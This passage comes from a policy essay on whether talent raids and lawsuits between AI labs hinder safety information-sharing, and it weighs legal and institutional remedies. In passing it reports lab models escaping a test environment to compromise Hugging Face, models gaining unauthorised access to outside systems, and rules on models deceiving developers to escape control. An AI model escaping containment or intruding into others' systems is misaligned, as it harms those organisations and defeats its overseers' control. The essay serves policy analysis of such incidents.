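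The quarrel was about products, and neither company linked it to staff, but it shows how hard it can be to separate safety work from competition. When OpenAI's engineers asked Claude for something dangerous and compared its answer with GPT-5's, they were both testing safety and studying a competitor. A lab angry about a raid could cut off a competitor's access and unintentionally end the safety testing too. Anthropic avoided this by explicitly exempting safety evaluations, but OpenAI then had to rely on Anthropic's view of what counted as one.

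### Information about copied outputs

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about other companies copying their models through distillation. A company asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can give it much of the stronger model's ability for far less money. Many uses are legitimate, and labs often distil their own large models into smaller ones. Meserole calls distillation adversarial when a company does it on an industrial scale and against the model provider's terms.

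OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published warnings about adversarial distillation within two weeks of each other in February. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. But Meserole's testimony two months later makes the report more credible, because Meserole treated adversarial distillation as a serious threat and asked for clearer legal guidance on what companies may tell each other about it.

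OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic cooperated even though engineers were moving from the first two to Anthropic in large numbers in 2025. Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China* remarked that one would normally expect these companies to be poaching each other's engineers, and they were still doing so while they cooperated.

Sharing this information does not require much trust, however. If one lab blocks a customer who then opens accounts with another, both labs benefit from comparing notes. A list of suspicious accounts also reveals little about the sender's own training methods, since it mostly describes someone else's behaviour. And the three companies had a financial motive, because the copying reportedly costs them billions of dollars.

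Whether this counts as sharing information about safety is debatable. Meserole argues that it does because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the company that made the copy releases it openly, anyone can use it for an attack. That danger seems real, but the labs would have wanted to stop the copying even if the copies were harmless.

Bloomberg did not name Meta as taking part. Meta had no reasoning model of its own until April 2026, so Chinese companies had less reason to copy its outputs and Meta had less information to offer. This is a simpler explanation than lingering distrust, though distrust is also possible. Bloomberg did not name Amazon or Microsoft either, though neither had raided OpenAI.

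### Joint statements and the Paris Call

The labs made several public commitments together in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, after every major lab had disclosed security incidents. In July, OpenAI said its models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to systems during tests in which they were accidentally connected to the internet.

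Public disclosures like these let a lab warn rivals it doesn't trust, so publication can partly replace private warnings between labs that are fighting. But a company usually publishes later than it could send a private message, and it has to leave out details that would help an attacker.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's account that the three had first wanted federal oversight but went ahead on their own when a draft White House order stalled. They modelled the plan on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, though its enforcement powers were still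 unclear. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic only three months earlier, but it was evidently still willing to work with both companies. Neither move was a raid on a whole team, though, and Google has not accused either man of taking anything.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, but not Google or Meta. According to the text published by the French presidency, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also records this statement. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*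 reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said participants in talks in Paris had supported three priorities, including faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

The signatories promised to share such alerts but set no deadline, so a company could probably wait weeks before alerting a rival and still claim to have kept its promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether the signatories are keeping their promises.

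Neither Meta nor Google signed the Paris Call, yet Google was planning a standards body with OpenAI and sharing information with it about copied outputs. Refusing to sign is therefore a poor sign of how willing a company is to cooperate with OpenAI, and Meta's absence may not have resulted from its quarrel with OpenAI. Companies may have had doubts about the text or about making promises to foreign governments.

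### Comparing the labs pair by pair

If fights over staff have reduced information-sharing, labs that have fought should share less with each other than labs that have not, and less than they did before the fight. The table lists what is publicly known.

| Labs | Fight over staff | Lawsuit over staff | Known sharing before | Known sharing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Meta | Meta hired ten OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025 | None known | Both signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025 | Both still belonged to the Forum in June 2026, but it does not report who shares with whom |
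| OpenAI and xAI | Several xAI employees left for OpenAI in 2025 | xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 | None known | None known |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No single raid, but a steady flow of engineers, mostly to Anthropic | None known | Both signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025 | Joint tests in 2025; information about copied outputs and the Paris Call in 2026 |
| Google with OpenAI and Anthropic | Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic in June 2026 | None known | The Forum's agreement; information about copied outputs | A joint standards body, planned by September 2026 |

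The table appears to fit the idea that hostility reduces sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no lawsuit over staff and cooperate the most visibly, OpenAI and xAI have a lawsuit and no known cooperation, and OpenAI and Meta fall in between.

The order of events does not support the claim that these fights reduced information-sharing. OpenAI and xAI had no known sharing arrangement before the lawsuit, so there was no known sharing for it to reduce. OpenAI and Meta had signed an agreement shortly before the raid, and both were still parties to it a year later. No pair in the table is known to have shared information regularly and then stopped sharing after a fight over staff.

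The table also can't show how a lawsuit affects companies that already share information with each other. xAI and Apple were both outside the Forum when they sued OpenAI, and no member is known to have sued another over departing staff. Perhaps members are reluctant to sue a company they depend on for warnings, or perhaps none has had strong enough evidence of theft. With so few companies, the absence of suits could easily be chance. Sharing would most likely suffer if one member accused another of stealing its training methods, but that has apparently not happened yet.

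OpenAI and Anthropic are also an imperfect comparison for the other pairs. They never had a dramatic fight over staff, so there is no clear date before and after which to compare their cooperation. Anthropic has also gained more engineers from OpenAI than it has lost to it. OpenAI therefore had more reason to feel injured, yet it took part in the joint tests and praised Anthropic's researchers in its report. This suggests that a steady loss of staff to a rival does not by itself prevent cooperation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a sudden raid and almost no evidence about the effect of a lawsuit.

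The private warnings that labs send each other would be the best measure of information-sharing, but outsiders can't see them. To detect a change, someone would need to know how many warnings each lab sent to each of the others every month, how detailed they were and how quickly they arrived. The Forum may have some of this information but has not published any.

### What people at the labs have said

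There is little direct testimony that disputes over staff have affected sharing. Zaremba came closest when he spoke to Zeff about the joint tests. He asked how rival companies could agree on common rules for safety work while spending billions of dollars and fighting a "war for talent, users, and the best products". He evidently saw competition for staff as one of several pressures on cooperation. He did not say that it had stopped OpenAI from sharing information, though he was speaking a few weeks after Meta had hired ten of his colleagues.

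Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff that he wanted to increase collaboration "wherever it's possible across the safety frontier" and hoped OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access to Claude. Researchers on both sides were publicly asking for more contact in the same month that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's engineers. Safety researchers may feel less hostile to their rivals than executives and product teams do. But both men were helping to announce a successful joint project, and people usually don't dwell on what went wrong on such occasions.

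When discussing how to improve information-sharing in testimony to Congress, Meserole called for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law, and on whether information they volunteer to the government might become public, but did not mention fights over staff. Few people are better placed to know whether the members had become less open, so the omission is some evidence that staff disputes were not the main obstacle. It is not strong evidence, because the director of an industry body is unlikely to tell Congress that two of its members have stopped talking to each other.

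Lower-ranking employees have even less reason to speak. An engineer whose contact at another lab stopped replying after a raid might not know why, and explaining it to a journalist could reveal confidential information about both companies. One would expect this shortage of testimony whether staff disputes had done no harm or had quietly done a moderate amount.

### Other reasons why labs hold back

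Even if outsiders discovered that two labs had started sharing less information, a fight over staff would be only one possible cause. Another is antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Regulators can treat an exchange of sensitive information as a sign of such an agreement. If two labs discussed a dangerous capability and both then delayed a product, someone might accuse them of arranging the delay. Several labs could face a similar accusation if they refused to serve a customer after sharing information about distillation.

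The antitrust risk is serious enough that the Forum's members worked with lawyers for about a year before signing their agreement, and they did so before Meta's raid. Antitrust law may therefore explain why labs share less overall than safety researchers would like. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI shares information with Anthropic but has no known exchange with xAI, since the same law applies to all three.

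Reporting rules may also discourage labs from sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if telling other companies about a problem triggers a duty to report it to a government, companies will "rationally limit what they share". As governments introduce more of these rules, labs could become more guarded with each other for reasons unrelated to recruitment.

Commercial secrecy explains some of the behaviour that might be blamed on raids. Anthropic's terms would have barred OpenAI from using Claude to develop a competing product even if nobody had ever moved between the two companies. Labs also worry about how their findings will look to the public. The commenter who discussed the Forum's agreement thought that lawyers and communications staff might be more willing to approve sending worrying research to other labs than publishing it, because sending it privately would cause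 less of a public-relations problem. If so, a private channel could increase sharing even between companies that are careful about their secrets. But raids can also increase secrecy, because a lab that has just lost a team has more reason to guard what the team knew.

For OpenAI and xAI, the most obvious alternative explanation is Elon Musk's older feud with OpenAI, which was already in court when xAI sued. Musk has been willing to do business with another of xAI's competitors. The Standard reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use data centres built to train xAI's models. The deal shows that the hostility towards OpenAI does not extend to every rival. It doesn't show that xAI would share safety information with Anthropic, because renting out computers for a very large sum is quite different from giving away warnings.

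Labs sometimes cooperate despite a long history of disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic ran joint tests even though former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Jan Leike had publicly broken with OpenAI only a year earlier.

Labs on good terms may still exchange few warnings because they have different products or disagree about what is dangerous. The Forum's agreement covers "capabilities of concern", and a company will only think to warn others about a capability it considers concerning. A company that thinks fears about biological weapons are exaggerated might run fewer tests for that risk and have less to report. A company that releases its models openly, as Meta has done with some of its own, may also find a report about a new jailbreak less useful, because it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

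Any harm the fights did to information-sharing is also harder to detect because the dangers changed over the same period. Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, leading models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, criminals and state-backed hackers started using them, and several labs' own models broke into systems during tests. These threats gave rivals more reason to talk to each other, whatever they thought of each other's recruiting. Sharing may have grown as a result, and it might have grown faster if the companies had trusted each other more.

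## What could reduce the hostility while leaving people free to change jobs?

In the 2000s, several large Silicon Valley companies illegally promised not to recruit from each other. Such promises would be the most direct way to end talent raids between AI labs, but the lawful remedies are more modest. Some slow departures or check what recruits bring with them. Others don't restrict hiring and are meant to make safety warnings depend less on goodwill.

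### Why labs can't promise not to recruit from each other

By 2007 Apple had made no-poach agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had made others with Intel and Intuit. The companies promised not to "cold call" each other's staff, which meant approaching someone who had not applied for a job. The agreement with Intuit restricted only Google. Senior executives managed the agreements themselves. When Apple complained that Google had broken their agreement, Google investigated and reported back, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010). Adobe agreed to Apple's terms because it was likely to face retaliation if it refused.

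The agreements may well have prevented some quarrels between executives, but they harmed employees, who never heard about jobs that might have suited them and couldn't use a rival's offer to get a raise. The companies had not told employees about the agreements.

The Justice Department sued the six companies in September 2010 and announced a settlement the same day that banned them from making such agreements for five years. The department treated the agreements as unlawful "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without considering how much harm they did or whether the companies had a good reason. AI labs could not defend a general no-poach agreement by arguing that it reduced hostility and helped them share safety warnings. In 2016 the department warned that it would prosecute new no-poach agreements as crimes.

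A class action on behalf of about 64,000 employees followed. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low, and in 2015 she approved a $415 million settlement paid by Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. That came to roughly $6,500 per person before legal fees. AI labs would risk much more because their staff earn so much. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. If a no-poach agreement had cut those awards by 10% for 3,000 people, they would have lost $450 million in one year, and American antitrust law triples proven damages.

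The 2010 settlement still allowed narrow no-recruiting clauses as part of a real collaboration. Such a clause had to be reasonably necessary to the project, identify the employees it covered, cover only those who would work directly on the project, and end on a set date or event. For example, two labs that each assigned six engineers to joint safety tests might try to agree not to recruit those twelve until the tests were over.

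Even a narrow no-recruitment clause could be hard to defend. The Justice Department cited the six companies' successful collaborations with others, without such broad agreements, as evidence against them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any known promise about recruitment, which makes it harder to argue that such a promise is necessary. The settlement also left open whether section 16600, which bans restraints on taking a job in California, would forbid a clause that federal law allows.

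Antitrust law forbids labs from agreeing not to raid each other, but a lab may still decide on its own not to raid a particular rival. If it asks the rival to do the same in return, it is proposing an illegal deal.

### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

Outside California, a lab can often slow departures through its employment contracts. British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it restricts the employee no more than is reasonably needed to protect the employer's legitimate interests. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) relayed reports that London-based DeepMind was using such clauses to keep some staff from joining rivals like OpenAI or Microsoft for months after they quit. Some senior researchers reportedly had to take a year of paid "garden leave". Google defended the clauses as standard.

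A delay of that length would make a talent raid less damaging. Leading models improve every few months, so much of what a researcher remembers about an unreleased model would be public or out of date by the time they started at a rival. The team they left would also have time to take over their work. Paid leave therefore addresses OpenAI's most reasonable complaint about Meta in 2025, which was how quickly researchers left.

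The lab pays the researcher not to work, and the researcher loses up to a year in a fast-moving field. Critics of DeepMind's noncompete clauses say the clauses stifle talent and may push researchers abroad. They can also idle safety researchers. Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, but under a one-year ban he would have had to wait until May 2025 to join a rival and do the work he had resigned over.

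Studies of American states show how non-competes harm employees more generally. After Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, job moves rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%, according to *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022). *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to other states after the state began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. American non-competes are usually unpaid, however, so these studies may overstate the harm to someone who receives full salary during a year-long non-compete.

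DeepMind's experience suggests that such clauses do not solve a lab's staffing problems. Nolan reports that DeepMind went from about 12 hires per departure in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% in about three years. More people might have left without the clauses, but the clauses may also have put off recruits who worried about how hard it would be to leave.

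Non-competes did not make DeepMind more open either. In April 2025, the same month as the reports about garden leave, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products, which other labs' safety teams would want to read. DeepMind was worried about competitors reading its papers, which a non-compete does not prevent.

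### Careful hiring

Labs in California have to rely mainly on how they handle hiring and departures. The easiest precaution is a written warning. OpenAI says it tells employees that it does not want other companies' confidential information, and it says every recruit must agree not to bring any or use it at work.

A warning like this helps a lab in court, but its effectiveness depends on the managers who apply it. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring parts to their interviews. If that happened, the written rule failed because a senior interviewer ignored it.

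Rules for interviewers are therefore at least as important as warnings to recruits. A lab could tell interviewers to discuss published work or set a made-up problem, and forbid questions about unreleased products or internal code names. Interviewers could stop a candidate who starts describing a former employer's settings, and keep a record of the questions they ask. Jasmine El Hamidi, a lawyer quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026), says employers should never encourage candidates to share inside information. She also warns against pressing a recruit to start before their notice period ends, because the old employer could hold both the recruit and the new employer liable.

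These rules make interviews less informative, and a manager in a hurry to fill a team may resent them. They also can't prevent a candidate from mixing general skill with a secret in one answer. But a record of proper questions would let a lab answer an accusation like xAI's about the presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

The new employer can help keep a rival's files out by giving each recruit a clean laptop and blocking personal cloud storage on it. It could also search the recruit's own phone and computer, but that would intrude on their privacy and might expose the rival's secrets to its own staff. It would be safer to have an outside examiner do the search and report only whether there is a problem.

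The old employer can ask departing employees to certify that they have returned everything. Li signed such a certificate at xAI, which says it discovered his upload ten days later. The request may remind an honest person about an old phone or a forgotten folder, but it will not stop someone determined to take files.

Employers can also make it easier for people to leave without taking company information. OpenAI alleges that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to people who had left and were trying to leave the channels. It makes a similar complaint about Apple's use of personal iCloud accounts. OpenAI was defending itself in both cases, so its description may be unfair. But a lab that keeps work off personal devices and closes accounts on an employee's last day would suspect fewer innocent people.

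### Private notice before a lawsuit

When a lab finds that a former employee has taken files, it can write to the new employer before suing. The new employer can then look for the files, remove them and keep the recruit away from related work. This protects the secret faster than a trial would, and nobody has to make a public accusation.

OpenAI says its lawyers tried to settle matters this way with xAI but got no reply before xAI sued. Apple makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which says Apple's letter went to the wrong person.

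Each lab could avoid that last problem by naming a lawyer to receive such letters and promising an answer within, say, five working days. The accuser's fear of describing a secret to the company it suspects of stealing it is harder to remove. The accuser could give an outside examiner a list of hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from the contents of files. Identical files have the same hash, so the examiner could search the other company's systems without either side revealing its code. This method finds exact copies, even renamed ones, but misses edited files and anything a researcher remembers.

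Giving notice also warns a guilty recipient, who might delete the evidence, so the accuser would want an immediate written promise to preserve records. If it has good reason to expect deletion, it should probably go to court first, as xAI did against Li after their private arrangement broke down. Notice works best between companies that already expect honest answers from each other, so it is better for preventing hostility than for ending it.

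### A neutral body and rules agreed in advance

Careful hiring may prevent some accusations, but when a lab does make one, labs may stop warning each other. A neutral body could help by removing the sender's name and any details of training methods from a lab's warning before passing it on. American aviation has had a comparable system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish them and removes identifying details before publishing their reports.

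For AI labs, such a body would reduce the risk that a rival's warning contains a secret. Lawyers could let engineers read the warning because it would already have been checked for secrets. The body could also count each lab's contributions and report whether any lab was taking warnings without sending them, which would settle some suspicions.

However, reports would be hard to keep anonymous among so few companies, because a report about an unusual feature may identify the only lab that has it. The body would also hold a list of weaknesses in every leading model, which hackers and spies would want. A court could order the body to hand over its records unless a law protected them.

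It would also need access that a lab could not easily restrict. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. The state could build on that framework, though assessing a model's risks differs from passing warnings between competitors.

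Labs could also agree in advance on narrow categories of information that engineers may send to other labs without asking a lawyer each time. The Frontier Model Forum already names broad categories. A narrower version might be a form that lawyers approve once, with spaces for the text of a jailbreak, the accounts that used it and the date, but none for how the lab trained its model.

This would make each warning less burdensome, so a lab would need less trust before sharing was worthwhile. But a new kind of danger may not fit the form, and the warning would then go back to the lawyers when speed mattered most.

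The labs could add a promise not to use warnings as evidence against each other in a trade-secret suit. Courts usually respect agreements between parties about evidence, though this one would not bind a company that had not signed it. A lab might object that a rival could steal a method and then use the warning that mentioned it as a defense. The promise would meet most of that objection if it covered only the warning itself and left other proof of theft admissible.

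Antitrust guidance would remove a different obstacle. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could publish a similar statement about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities that explicitly excluded prices, release dates and pay. It would cost the labs nothing, but people who suspect the industry of collusion might object, and they would be right if labs used safety meetings to agree on whom to serve. The guidance would also not protect anyone against a trade-secret claim.

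### Legal duties to report incidents

A government can require labs to report incidents even if they don't trust anyone. California did so in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to the text on Counsel Stack, developers of leading models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

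The report can be very short. The form asks for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a plain description of it and whether the lab was using the model internally. Labs can submit the report through a confidential state channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The state must consider trade secrets before sharing a report. These protections address much of what would worry a lab's lawyers.

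But the law covers few incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four incident categories require actual harm, such as physical injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

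The Hugging Face break-in, which involved 17,600 hacking actions over several days, apparently fell outside SB 53. A state official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI had opposed the law but later wanted it strengthened (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

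State officials agree that California's AI safety framework needs strengthening. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing. The recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

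The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matters to a lab that expects a lawsuit. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

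Nobody is sure how serious an incident has to be before the EU rules require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI has filed at least one report the Act may not have required. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the European Commission as saying that OpenAI sent no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

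Reporting an attack to a government does not by itself warn other labs. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not name other labs as recipients. From 2027 the state must also produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed, but a rival that relied on it could learn about an attack a year late.

Labs can learn from each other faster through publication. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in publicly on 21 July. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Anthropic announced this nine days after OpenAI's statement. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to find a problem it had missed, and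 Anthropic did not need a private channel or OpenAI's goodwill to learn from it.

The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting rules discourage sharing. Lawmakers could address this by requiring labs to report an incident whether or not they have told anyone else about it. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem in laws that require a report only when a company has carried out a risk assessment, because the company can avoid reporting by not doing one.

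### What would survive a lawsuit between two labs

Suppose one lab is suing another over stolen training methods when its engineers discover a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. An engineer who wants to write directly to the other lab would probably have to wait for a lawyer's approval. Antitrust guidance would still apply, but the lawyer would be worried about the trade-secret case.

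Labs are more likely to use a warning form during a dispute if they approved it beforehand, especially if both have promised not to use warnings as evidence. Sending it through a neutral body would also help, since the two companies would not have to correspond with each other. Routine warnings would probably continue, but unusual ones might not. Either lab could still withdraw, because participation would be voluntary.

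A legal duty is the only one of these remedies that neither lab can suspend. A lab can't miss a deadline in California or ignore the EU's AI Office because it is suing a competitor. But the duty would protect the competitor only if a jailbreak counted as a reportable incident and the government passed the warning on quickly. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should have the power to alert vulnerable companies where appropriate. Governments could do this through a neutral body that removes the sender's secrets from the warning, so that a lab could warn a company it is suing without trusting it.
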